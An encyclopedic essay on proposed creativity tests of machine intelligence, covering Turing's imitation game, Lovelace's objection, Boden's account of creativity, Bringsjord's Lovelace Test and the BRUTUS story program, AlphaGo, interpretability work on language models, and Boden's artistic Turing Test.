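# Tests of creativity and novel problem-solving as measures of machine intelligence

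## Why creativity was proposed as a test of machine intelligence

Tests of machine creativity judge an artificial system by what it makes or by how it handles problems that are new to it. Since 2001, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many of these tests as alternatives to the Turing Test, which judges a machine by whether it can pass for a person in written conversation. Some require a story or a picture, others the solution to an unfamiliar puzzle, and a few new mathematics. Their proposers hoped that originality would be harder to fake than conversation. Most of the arguments for and against that idea are older than the tests.

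### The Turing Test and the complaint about deception

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties, a person and a machine, and must say which is which. The machine's task is to cause a wrong answer, and the person's is to help the interrogator reach the right one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. The game is appealing as a test because conversation can turn to sonnets, chess or sums without warning, so a machine needs a wide range of abilities to keep up.

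To pass the Turing test, a machine also has to deceive the interrogator. Turing accepted this. He wrote that a machine given arithmetic problems "would deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator", because perfect accuracy would give it away. In 2001, the AI researchers Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci objected in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* that attempts to pass had sunk into "shallow symbol manipulation" meant to trick people, and they blamed the structure of the test itself. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman later became the standard example. It played a teenager with imperfect English, which excused its mistakes, and in 2014 it fooled a third of the judges in a public contest. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Turing Test of Computer Intelligence Is Too Easy*, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked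 it how many legs a camel has, it replied "Something between 2 and 4 ...", and it gave the same reply when he asked about an ant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a fair defence of Turing on this point. In Turing's game, the interrogator knows that one party is a machine, and the machine must succeed at a high rate over many trials to pass. If prize contests attract programs built to fool judges, that is a flaw in the contests.

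That defence was easy to maintain while no machine could meet the stricter conditions. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes an experiment with nearly 500 participants, in which interrogators chatted with a person and a language model side by side for five minutes, or fifteen in a replication. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when the researchers had told it what sort of character to play, but the same model scored only 36 percent without that instruction. The lowest scores were 21 percent for GPT-4o, a capable modern model, and 23 percent for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Both comparisons are hard to reconcile with the idea that the score measures intelligence. Cameron Jones, one of the researchers, calls the test "a game about lying", and his colleague Ben Bergen thinks it increasingly measures humanlikeness.

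Mark Riedl, who works on automated storytelling at Georgia Tech, had wanted a different test well before that result. He told the interviewer for New Scientist's *How Creative Is Your Computer?* (2014) that the Turing Test is too easy and that creativity should be the benchmark instead.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The idea that machines cannot be creative is as old as the first design for a general-purpose computer, Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. In her notes of 1843, Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Originating something, in her sense, means producing something new that the machine's instructions did not already contain. If no machine can do that, the credit for anything clever a machine produces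 belongs to the person or team that built it.

Turing granted that Lovelace had no evidence that the machines of her day could originate anything, but denied that this settled the matter for all machines. He also asked who can be certain that their own original work did not simply grow from a seed planted by teaching. He thought a stronger version of the objection was that a machine can never take us by surprise. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency", he replied, largely because he calculated hastily and got his expectations wrong. A critic might credit the surprise to a creative act in Turing's own mind rather than to the machine, but he answered that being surprised takes just as much of a creative act when the cause is another person or a book. He suspected that the objection rested on the fallacy that whoever knows a fact sees all its consequences at once, when working them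 out can take effort and reveal something new.

Turing's argument that machines surprise him is weak because the surprise can come from his own carelessness. A man who misreads his own wiring will be surprised by a doorbell, even though the doorbell has originated nothing. Bringsjord and his co-authors made this objection, and their Lovelace Test tries to fix the problem by replacing surprise with the designer's inability to explain the output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with Turing, arguing that people originate something in nearly every conversation because they keep producing new sentences that suit the moment, so the Turing Test already covers origination in the ordinary sense.

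Machines can surprise people for reasons other than human haste. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes a University of Sussex team that used an evolutionary program, which varies designs at random and keeps the best, to produce oscillator circuits in real hardware. They ended up with a primitive radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour depended partly on a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in on a workbench. Nobody had known how to order the machine to produce this receiver, but few people would call the circuit inventive, so even a surprise of this kind falls short of what Lovelace had in mind.

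A better case against Lovelace, which Boden also uses, is AARON, a program that draws and colours pictures. Its designer, the painter Harold Cohen, said that he was a first-class colourist but that AARON was a world-class one. Boden concedes that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, but she says this is very different from the programmer telling it what to do.

### Boden's account of creativity

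Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she counts an idea or artefact as creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. In a test, an artefact is whatever the system produces for judges to assess, such as a story, a proof or a plan. Mustard in a custard is new and surprising, but it isn't creative unless somebody enjoys it. Value is the condition that no instrument can measure, because people decide what is interesting, useful or beautiful, and they change their minds.

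Boden distinguishes two senses in which an idea can be new. A P-creative idea (P for psychological) is new to the mind that had it, while an H-creative idea (H for historical) is, as far as anyone knows, new in all of human history. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's remark is imaginative and P-creative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. Boden adds a condition that matters a great deal for machines, which is that the remark would count for much less if an adult had been coaxing the girl towards figures of speech and had mentioned some of the key ideas.

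Most ideas belong to a conceptual space, the set of ideas that a style or way of thinking allows, together with the rules that define it. The space of noughts and crosses is so small that people have already made every possible move in it, but they will never run out of new limericks to write.

Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. The first, combinational creativity, joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Cartoonists used to draw Ken Livingstone, the first elected Mayor of London, with the crest and tail of a newt. The joke worked because he was known for his fondness for newts, and without such a link the pairing would have been random. The second, exploratory creativity, searches within a conceptual space. A street artist who draws portraits every day may find that the usual way of sketching can also capture the hint of a smile. Boden likens this to a driver leaving the motorway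 for a small road that was already on the map.

Transformational creativity changes the rules that define the space. Even a skilled writer of limericks cannot produce blank verse without dropping or bending a rule of the form. Similarly, chemists once assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring structure for benzene. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, and this change of rule opened up aromatic chemistry.

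The line between exploring and transforming is blurry, as Boden admits. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins has argued that transformation is just exploration among the rules themselves. Any rule change, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before, so a test that demands transformation needs someone to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Judges disagree about this.

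Boden also thought, in 2009, that combination would be the hardest of the three for computers, although it is the easiest for people. A machine can easily pair ideas at random, but picking out the valuable pairs takes the associations that an adult builds up over a lifetime. Her best example of a program that could combine ideas was JAPE, which used a network of some 30,000 word entries to make riddles of the "cereal killer" sort. Language models have since acquired many of the missing associations by training on an enormous quantity of human writing, but this also makes it harder to tell whether a model has made a connection itself or repeated one from its training text.

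### Two claims about creativity and intelligence

The proposal to test intelligence through creativity can rest on the claim that making certain things requires intelligence, or on the different claim that intelligence requires creativity. The two claims support different conclusions from a test result, but they are easy to confuse, and some writers assert both. Sharma, in *Towards Generally Intelligent Machines*, hypothesises that being creative across a wide variety of environments is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence in machines.

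If making a certain kind of artefact requires intelligence, passing a test that asks for one is evidence of intelligence, because an unintelligent system could hardly have made it. Failing is only weak evidence against intelligence, since many intelligent beings cannot write a decent story. If instead intelligence requires creativity, failing a test of creativity is evidence that a system lacks intelligence, but passing may not show that it is intelligent, because unintelligent systems might be creative too.

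Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate systems are intelligent, and that 40 percent of the intelligent ones and 2 percent of the others can write the required story. A pass then raises the probability that a system is intelligent from 50 percent to about 95 percent, while a failure lowers it only to about 38 percent. If instead 98 percent of the intelligent systems and 40 percent of the others pass, a failure lowers the probability to about 3 percent, but a pass raises it only to about 71 percent.

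Anyone who treats an artefact as evidence that a machine is intelligent has to defend the claim that making it requires intelligence. In *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, Riedl (2014) defends this claim explicitly, but only for certain types of artefact. His main example is fiction. He argues that inventing a story requires commonsense knowledge, planning, an understanding of what other minds believe and feel, and command of language.

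This is plausible for people but less obvious for machines, because the list describes how humans write stories, and a quite different process might produce the same text. Boden recalls that IBM's Deep Blue once played chess so unlike a computer that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, accused its makers of cheating, yet it could do nothing except play chess. Biological evolution is an even starker example, since Boden calls it hugely creative and it has no mind. The claim therefore cannot cover creativity in general. It has to specify a kind of artefact, and someone then has to show that no shortcut could produce it.

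The claim that intelligence requires creativity seems more plausible in a modest form. Boden holds that creativity is an aspect of ordinary intelligence, that it rests on everyday abilities such as memory and perception, and that everyone has some of it. If she is right, a machine that never had even a small P-creative idea, one new to the machine itself, would lack an aspect of ordinary intelligence. Most people cannot write a symphony, so a machine's failure to write one does not show that it lacks intelligence. The AI pioneer Seymour Papert used the term "the superhuman human fallacy" for the mistake of declaring that AI has failed because it cannot match the greatest human achievements.

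### Judging the tests themselves

Even if creativity is evidence of intelligence, a creativity test is useful only if it measures creativity. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A mathematics exam written in difficult English has poor construct validity because weak readers will fail it however well they calculate. The Turing Test has the same problem as a measure of intelligence if a paragraph telling a model to play a character can double its score.

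Predictive validity, or transfer for short, is the degree to which test scores predict performance outside the test. A driving test has it if people who pass go on to have fewer accidents than people who fail. A test can have predictive validity without construct validity. Among children, shoe size predicts reading ability rather well, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it doesn't measure reading ability. For machines, the most important thing to predict is autonomy, the ability to complete a real task acceptably without human guidance.

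Another problem is contamination, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, which is like seeing the exam paper in advance. Turing considered a similar problem, a machine that contained a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on from time to time. His remedy was an oral examination, in which the examiner asks the supposed poet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", then asks further questions. Teachers use the same method to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

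An extreme case of this worry is Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary creature that looks up every response in a vast stored table. Nobody could build one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a calculation that just fifty conversational exchanges would require a table whose number of entries has more than 22,000 digits. But a fixed test with a few hundred published questions needs only a few hundred entries, and a language model may have learned them without anyone intending it.

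Contamination is a particular problem for tests of creativity, because whether an idea is P-creative depends on what the system had already encountered, which is very hard to establish when the training data is the size of a large library. H-creative results avoid most of this difficulty, because if nobody had the idea before, the system had no copy to learn from. But even among intelligent people, almost everyone fails a test that requires H-creativity, so a machine's failure is very weak evidence that it lacks intelligence.

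## The Lovelace Test: can the designer explain the output?

Bringsjord and colleagues proposed the Lovelace Test in 2001. They took Lovelace's standard literally and wanted a test that only a machine capable of originating something could pass. A machine passes if it produces something and its designers cannot explain how. The designers judge the machine because they are the hardest people to fool, whereas a chatbot might fool an interrogator.

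### The three conditions

Bringsjord, in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, an article from the same year, complains that in Turing-style contests the real match is between human programmers and human judges, with the computation "along for the ride". He then defines the alternative. An artificial agent A, which H designed, passes if and only if:

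1. A outputs o;
2. A can repeat the process that led to o, which was no fluke of the hardware;
3. neither H nor anyone with the same knowledge and resources can explain, in terms of A's architecture, knowledge base and core functions, how A produced o.

The architecture is the program's overall organisation, the knowledge base is the information it has stored, and the core functions are the operations it performs on that information. Bringsjord calls the Lovelace Test a meta-test because the output, o, can be anything. If o is a proof, the test is of mathematical originality, and if o is a reply in a conversation, the test is of conversation, as in Turing's game.

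The second condition, repeatability, rules out accidents. Heffner (2022), in the undergraduate thesis *A Critique of the Interpretations and Prospects of Artificial Intelligence*, recounts an example from the 2001 paper in which a robot assembling a car fixes the spare tyre to the bumper by mistake. The robot would not get credit for a new car design. The condition also requires that a machine that has written one excellent story be able to write others as good.

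The third condition concerns a relation between the designer, the machine and the output, so the same story could pass if one machine wrote it and fail if another did. This follows from Lovelace's complaint, which was about who deserves the credit. If the designer can explain the output by the facts and rules they gave the machine, the credit belongs to the designer. If nobody can explain it that way, only the machine is left to credit. The condition also deals with trickery, because a chatbot's designer knows which tricks it uses.

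Bringsjord gives the designer, H, generous resources for explaining the output. H knows how the program works and what it has stored, may freeze it and inspect its parts, and may take months or even a year or two. A scientist who followed the design at every step can stand in for H.

In his example of a successful explanation, mathematicians have failed for decades to find out whether a formula follows from a set of axioms. Somebody gives the axioms and the negation of the formula to OTTER, a theorem-proving program, which combines them by fixed rules until it reaches a contradiction. This proves the formula, and newspapers call the machine brilliant. Something close to this happened in the 1990s, when a theorem prover settled the Robbins problem, an open question in algebra. Bringsjord holds that the machine in his example fails the Lovelace Test, because its designer can explain the result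 perfectly. The knowledge base is the statements that somebody typed in, the architecture is a search procedure, and the core functions are the rules of inference.

This standard is very easy to meet, because the designer only needs to know what kind of process produced the proof. The designer did not foresee the proof, could not have found it and may not have read it. Much of the trouble with the test comes from the question of whether such knowledge counts as an explanation.

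### BRUTUS

Bringsjord and Ferrucci had already built a program to try the test on, BRUTUS, which writes short stories about betrayal. In the best known, a student, Dave Striver, needs Professor Hart to sign his dissertation. Hart promises to, then refuses at the defence. The story ends with Hart in his office, saddened by Dave's failure and wondering how to help him. De Sousa (2000), reviewing *Artificial Intelligence and Literary Creativity*, the book about BRUTUS, called the stories intriguing and admired their correct English.

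In an online vote, people had trouble telling a BRUTUS story from human ones. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 7.3*, describes a website that showed visitors one story by BRUTUS and four by human authors, which the organisers had selected from the entries of 390 people. Only 25 percent of the 2,000 voters identified the computer's story, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

The program easily meets the first two conditions of the Lovelace Test, since it outputs a story and can do it again whenever somebody runs it. To judge the third, we have to trace how the program produces the story of Dave and Hart, which Wardrip-Fruin does in detail.

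BRUTUS starts with a formal description of betrayal and searches its stored data for two characters who fit. It finds them because its designers wrote them in. Hart's entry already contains an evil plan, to lie and refuse to sign, and the entry for the defence already lists him as a member of the committee. The program then runs what its designers call a simulation, in which each character carries out his plan as soon as the circumstances allow. Nothing unexpected can happen, because the designers wrote each action for a particular character. A story grammar then presents the setting, the goals and plans, the evil action, and the victim's state afterwards, in that order. Each item appears exactly once, so the grammar is nearly a sentence-by-sentence outline of the story. Further grammars supply the wording.

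Bringsjord picks out BRUTUS's sentence "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns." Research had found that bizarre material engages readers, so the program contains a list of bizarre modifiers, including "bleeding." It also has a template that compares one thing to another and attaches a modifier from the list. The image comes from Ferrucci's work on the templates, though it looks like a flash of inspiration. The designers can explain it completely, so BRUTUS fails the test, and Bringsjord puts quotation marks around "author" when he applies the word to the program.

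Wardrip-Fruin is harsher. The formal account of betrayal, which the makers presented as the key to the program, has no effect on the story. BRUTUS could pick a character at random and produce the same story, because the entries already specify who does what to whom. He writes that the project has "the rough shape of a literary hoax", though he suspects that it fooled its makers too. They had, though, written openly that human literary creativity lies beyond computation and that they wanted only to produce the appearance of it.

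Wardrip-Fruin also criticises creative distance, a measure that Bringsjord and Ferrucci proposed in their book. It is the gap a person perceives between a program's initial data and its output. If anyone can see how to get from one to the other, the program seems less creative. BRUTUS has almost no creative distance, but he wonders whether every statistical method that works on a lot of data would have plenty, since no human could carry out the calculations. The same worry applies to the Lovelace Test.

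### Could any machine pass?

Riedl considers the test unbeatable because anyone with the resources to build a machine can, given enough time, explain what it does. He thinks this holds for learning systems too, because one can deduce what data they would need to produce a given output.

The first part of this is doubtful. Dog breeders produced the border collie, but they cannot say how its brain picks out a straying sheep. Turing expected engineers to be in a similar position. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted his game to admit machines whose constructors could not satisfactorily describe how the machines worked, because they had built them largely by experiment. As for the data, a biographer may own every book a novelist read and still be unable to explain the novel.

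Heffner argues more carefully for the same conclusion. Every program consists of unambiguous operations, drawn from a finite stock, on stored values. A designer who knows the code and the values can therefore reduce any output to a series of such operations, so no ordinary computer can pass the test. The premise is true even for a large neural network. The series would run to trillions of multiplications, but a designer with enough time could print it.

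The printout might not explain anything, however. In Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?*, a 2020 interview, Bringsjord says that no neuroscientist has any idea how John Updike's brain produced a page of *The Witches of Eastwick*, and that we had better start paying attention to machines when they reach that point. But if a complete record of the steps counts as an explanation, then better laboratory equipment could have made Updike fail the test too, by recording the firing of every nerve cell in his head while he wrote the page.

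Bringsjord would not accept the comparison, because he believes human minds do things no algorithm can. In Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), he argues that mathematicians reason about infinite structures, whereas an algorithm must be finite. This argument isn't convincing as it stands, because a proof about an infinite set is itself a finite string of symbols, and computers routinely check such proofs. If the test needs this premise to let human authors pass but not machines, it will persuade only people who already agree with him about machines.

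Bringsjord does not seem to mind that machines may never pass. After Eugene Goostman's success, he told Vice that anyone who thinks intelligence requires a truly self-determining free will must find it very hard to imagine a machine achieving it. The magazine presented the test's difficulty as its purpose. That is a serious defect in a test, though it is fine in a statement of philosophical principle. If intelligent and unintelligent machines are equally certain to fail, failing is no evidence of which kind a machine is.

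### The designer's ignorance

The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people originate something in nearly every conversation, fits the three conditions better than one might expect. Nobody can explain a child's choice of remark in terms of what the child's brain has stored and how it works. If we count the parents as the designer, the child passes every time it speaks. A machine could produce exactly the same remark and fail, and the only difference would be how much somebody knows about the speaker.

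The Lovelace Test seems to measure the designer's ignorance. If two teams produced identical story-writing programs, one by careful design and the other by copying code it didn't understand, both programs would write the same story. The second team's program would pass the test because that team couldn't explain the story, while the first team's would fail. It would be odd to conclude that only the second team's program is creative.

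The formal definition adds to the problem by leaving out quality. Bringsjord introduces the idea with a designer called Jones whose machine produces a stunning piece of literature, but the first condition requires only an output. A payroll program would meet all three conditions if it were so tangled that its programmers could not find out, in two years of trying, why it underpaid everyone who joined the company in a leap year. Heffner reads the example of the spare tyre as ruling out bugs as well as hardware faults, but the second condition mentions only hardware, and a bug of this kind is repeatable.

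Bringsjord acknowledges part of the problem in the Mind Matters interview, where he says that the test needs updating because of machine learning. He would now appeal more rigorously to an ideal observer, who fully understands everything that has gone into the system even if no single developer does. If this observer still cannot explain the machine's work, he says, "we are dealing with something truly astonishing".

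The ideal observer solves the problem of the careless team, because a machine can no longer pass merely by confusing a designer with limited knowledge. But it also brings back Riedl's objection, since an observer who knows everything about an ordinary program can trace its every step. No ordinary machine could then pass, unless explaining an output takes more than tracing the steps. Bringsjord could say that it does, but then he would have to reconsider OTTER, for which he accepted a much weaker explanation.

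### AlphaGo and black boxes

In his 2001 article, Bringsjord took it for granted that nobody still hoped for a program that would learn, by crunching numbers, to produce convincing fictional characters. The systems that came to dominate AI learn in this way. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. Its designers choose the layout and the training data, but a training procedure sets the numbers, adjusting them until the outputs are good. The designers can look up any of these numbers and still not know why the network gave one answer rather than another, which is why people call such systems black boxes.

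AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind that plays the board game Go, is a good test case. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, it made a move so unconventional that many people called it creative. AlphaGo produced the move, and not through a hardware fluke, so it seems to have passed the test if its designers could not explain why the network favoured that move.

Robert Marks, who directs the centre that publishes Mind Matters and shares Bringsjord's scepticism about machines, raised this case in the second part of Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?*. Bringsjord replied that a simple algorithm on a fast enough machine will repeatedly do things "that are completely mysterious" to any human opponent. He granted that AlphaGo is different because it learns by a gradual process that people cannot follow. But he said the task is intrinsically easy, because we can define perfect play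 and we know that an algorithm for it exists. Such an algorithm would follow every possible line of play to the end and work backwards from the results. He said the same about cars that keep to their lane, because we know exactly what the system is supposed to do, even though we may not know how it learned to do it.

Bringsjord is right that being baffled by a machine proves little, but the rest of his answer in effect adds a fourth condition to the test, that nobody knows of an algorithm for the task, even a hopelessly slow one. The third condition is about how A produced o. In the OTTER example, the designer explains the proof by pointing to the search that OTTER actually ran. AlphaGo did not run the perfect algorithm for Go, and no computer could, because there are far too many lines of play. Knowing that the algorithm exists therefore does not explain how AlphaGo chose its move.

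This extra condition causes trouble in mathematics. A computer can list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one mechanically, so it will eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one. As in Go, the algorithm exists but takes far too long. Yet when Mind Matters asked Bringsjord in 2022 what machines would never manage, he named full-length novels and work at the frontiers of mathematics and logic. If a new proof would count as origination, he needs another reason to dismiss AlphaGo's move. He might reply that the best mathematics introduces new axioms and concepts, which no list of proofs from the old axioms will contain. That would still exclude most of what mathematicians do from counting as origination. The question already matters because AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

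In the 2020 interview, Bringsjord also distinguished problem-solving from origination. David Cope, who built programs that compose music, was willing to call a machine creative if it solved problems in a way that surprised people. Bringsjord "absolutely" rejects this. When Marks suggested that it would be creative of AlphaGo to play checkers without additional programming, Bringsjord answered that this would be problem-solving creativity, and not a large step, because the two games have the same formal structure. The next level up is m-creativity, which means using a thing for a purpose its makers never had in mind, and origination is far above that.

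Many people will feel that writing a great novel is different in kind from winning at Go, and the test was supposed to identify the difference. Under the 2001 definition, a machine originated something if its designer could not explain the output. If a machine can now produce output its designer cannot explain while still only solving problems, that criterion is no longer enough, and the definition needs another condition.

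Marks suggests that the missing ingredient is doing something the programmers did not intend, since AlphaGo did only what it was designed to do. A Mind Matters article about GPT-3, a language model from 2020, likewise observed that its programmers intended it to generate interesting responses to queries. This cannot be the missing ingredient, because in Bringsjord's own example Jones set out to build a machine that writes stories, and he cannot explain how it came to write this one. Marks (2022) states the matter better in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, where he asks whether the programmer, "looking back", can explain the result. That is the original third condition, and AlphaGo could still meet it.

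### The demand for a novel

Bringsjord told Marks that a novel "of the right sort" would get his attention, but he would first have to check that nobody had stored any of it in the machine beforehand. He admired how a few sentences in Flannery O'Connor's *The Violent Bear It Away* could make him feel what a character feels. He argued that we cannot say an algorithm could produce such sentences, even in theory, because we don't have the algorithm.

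If AlphaGo's move does not count because we can define perfect Go, then a neural network that wrote a fine novel should count, since nobody can define a perfect novel. But in the Mind Matters interview of December 2022, Bringsjord excluded such networks by setting two requirements. The machine must produce a remarkable artefact that earlier work did not anticipate, as nothing anticipated Proust's prose. And everyone who knows the system, including its designers and engineers, must be ready to swear that they do not know how it did it. Trained networks do not qualify, he said, because "we know what's inside those systems". He reasoned that engineers set up the learning process and knew what data went into it, and that the data was old.

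Requiring a remarkable artefact improves the test because it excludes the payroll program. But somebody now has to judge what is remarkable, so the test no longer rests on the designer's knowledge alone. The standard is also close to H-creativity, which nearly all intelligent people fail to reach.

Bringsjord's dismissal of trained networks is much less persuasive. Riedl made the same point about learning systems, but as a reason to replace the test, whereas Bringsjord uses it to explain why machines fail. Proust also learned from old data, and scholars know a great deal about what he read, but none of them thinks this explains how he wrote his sentences. By the same reasoning, knowing what a network was trained on does not explain how it produces its output.

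Bringsjord also made some predictions in 2022 that anyone can check. Could a machine take a single sentence and make from it a coherent and at least somewhat gripping story of 500 words? "Absolutely not", he said, unless it plagiarised. The task was an old favourite of his. He had built BRUTUS with a contest in mind that he called the short short story game, in which a human and a computer each write about 500 words from the same opening, such as the first sentence of Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*. He also gave machines "no chance" with a sum. Ryan has three apples and Jonathan has five, and the machine must say how many more they need to reach the seventh prime number, and why. (They need nine, because the seventh prime is 17.)

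Language models now do both of these things routinely. Even GPT-3 was "quite good at generating fiction", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This counts against Bringsjord's judgement of what trained networks can do, on which he partly bases his confidence that they will never pass the Lovelace Test. It does not refute the test itself, since he can say that the stories are not remarkable enough.

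### How much of a language model's output can people explain?

If we ignore the later additions and read the third condition literally, whether a language model passes depends on how much of its output people can explain. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network do, and they have made some progress toward such explanations.

Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a stand-in for the model out of parts that people can recognise, such as one that responds to the idea of a rabbit, and traced how these parts affect one another to produce an output. In one experiment, they gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found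 that the model represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings before it wrote the first word of that line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green" instead, it wrote one ending in "green".

This is a better explanation than the one Bringsjord accepted for OTTER, because it shows why the model produced this line and not another, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening. But their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a novel would be much harder to explain than a couplet. Under a literal reading of the third condition, the same model would pass on one poem and fail on the next, and it would lose the first pass once an improved method could explain that poem.

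The couplet raises another problem for the test. The experiment showed that the model chose a rhyme first and then wrote a line leading up to it, as many poets do. Before that, a sceptic could reasonably have supposed that it wrote one word at a time and found its rhymes by chance. Most people who learn this will think somewhat better of the model as a poet, but under the Lovelace Test it should lose credit, because somebody can now explain where the line came from.

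## Boden's version of the Turing Test for art

Margaret Boden's test judges a machine's art by how audiences respond to it, without considering the designer. A machine loses no credit if someone works out how it wrote a poem. Boden presented the idea at the University of Reading in October 2008, on the day the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing Test, was held there. The best chatbot fooled only 25 percent of the judges. *AISB Symposium on the Turing Test* (Andrew, 2009) recounts that Boden reported more successes in the arts. In a later paper, *The Turing test and artistic creativity* (Boden, 2010), she concluded that computer art had already passed "behaviourally", occasionally at a world-class level.

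### The two criteria

An artistic program passes Boden's test if it produces artwork that is

1. indistinguishable from a human being's work, and/or
2. as valuable aesthetically, in the eyes of its audience, as a human being's work.

Boden joins the two criteria with "and/or", so meeting either one is enough. This makes the test much easier than it looks, because it passes work that would fail if both were required. A program that draws crude stick figures passes on the first criterion if nobody can tell its drawings from a person's, even if they have little aesthetic value. A light show that obviously comes from a computer passes on the second if people find it as beautiful as a painting.

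The standard of comparison is also loose, since the human could be an art student or Mozart. Boden considers both levels, competent imitation of a known style and work that deserves attention in its own right.

Boden's test needs to let art pass either by being indistinguishable from human work or by its aesthetic value. For the Reading talk, she chose art that could not have been made without a computer and that had been accepted alongside handmade work. Such art is usually easy to tell from handmade art, so most of her examples can pass only on their aesthetic value.

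### The works that passed

AARON, Harold Cohen's drawing program, has the longest record. Boden notes that major galleries around the world have exhibited its pictures, and not just for their shock value. Cohen wanted to find the minimum conditions under which a set of marks works as an image, and they turned out to be modest. Futility Closet's *Turing's Paintbrush* (2015) quotes the philosopher David Carrier, who noticed that most viewers find recognisable shapes in AARON's work. One drawing seems to contain human figures, although the program followed only its usual twenty or thirty rules, so viewers who see people in it are supplying part of the image themselves.

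Emmy (from Experiments in Musical Intelligence), David Cope's composing program, wrote new music in the style of Bach, Beethoven, Chopin, Mahler and Scott Joplin, including full symphonies. Boden's strongest evidence is the reaction of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who knew Chopin's mazurkas well and had thought that traditional AI techniques could not produce music of human quality. He changed his mind after playing some of Emmy's mazurkas.

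Richard Brown's Mimetic Starfish was an animated image that appeared to be trapped inside a table in London's Millennium Dome. Sensors picked up visitors' movements and sounds, and a neural network adjusted the image in response. If someone shouted or thumped the table, the starfish froze like a frightened animal. Boden cites a *Times* journalist who called it "the best bit of the entire dome".

Her last example is a program by Ernest Edmonds that displays vertical stripes of colour. The stripes change continually, partly in response to the audience. In 2007, curators in Washington, D.C. showed it beside paintings by Mark Rothko, Clyfford Still and Kenneth Noland, in an exhibition for the fiftieth anniversary of the ColorField painters. Boden wrote that if this did not count as passing the Turing Test, "then I do not know what would".

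Most of this evidence comes from people who knew that a computer was involved, so it hardly bears on the first criterion. It is better evidence for the second, because the curators chose the works despite knowing this. But curators include works for many reasons, such as historical interest, and nobody seems to have asked visitors to rate the stripes against the Rothkos. Boden's evidence on whether people could tell the difference was mostly anecdotes about critics who admired a work and took back their praise when they learned that a machine had made it.

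Boden thinks AARON and Emmy passed the test in a relatively strong form, because Cohen and Cope wrote their programs and then let them run. For interactive art, she gives some or all of the credit to the programmer or the audience.

### Pease and Colton's objections

Alison Pease and Simon Colton work on computational creativity, the branch of AI that tries to build programs that think creatively. In their 2011 paper *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity*, they accepted that Boden's criteria are useful for judging art but denied that the criteria amount to a Turing Test.

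They complain first that nobody gets to question the artist. Turing's interrogator can follow up any answer, whereas Boden's audience can only look or listen. Pease and Colton suggest some requests that an interrogator might make of an artist:

- draw something warm;
- break the rules of Impressionism and draw something in the resulting style;
- show me your best painting and explain why you think it is good.

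They believed that no program in existence was anywhere close to coping with such an interrogation.

Boden's test has a large gap because it includes no questioning. She could fairly reply that a test for art should follow the ordinary practice of art, and gallery visitors do not question paintings either. But a computer that stored one unknown painting by a human master and printed it on demand would satisfy both of her criteria. Turing's oral examination was meant to catch this kind of cheating. It would also be easy to add now, because modern image generators take requests in plain language. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (Gajewska, 2025) makes this point about DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022.

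Pease and Colton's second complaint is that exhibition measures cultural impact, which a work can have even if the software isn't creative. Their main example is Starfish, which passes the test although its software does nothing that anyone would call remotely imaginative. They call Starfish a beautiful demonstration of neural networks, but Brown and his colleagues conceived, designed, programmed and evaluated it.

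Boden can accept all of this. She wrote in 2009 that interactive programs of this kind produce attractive results in noncreative ways, and that whether a computer could "really" be creative is a philosophical question with no clear answer. On this reading, her test shows that computers can generate art that people value, which many people had denied. This position is consistent, but it means that passing the test is not in itself evidence of intelligence, because a system can pass without even being creative.

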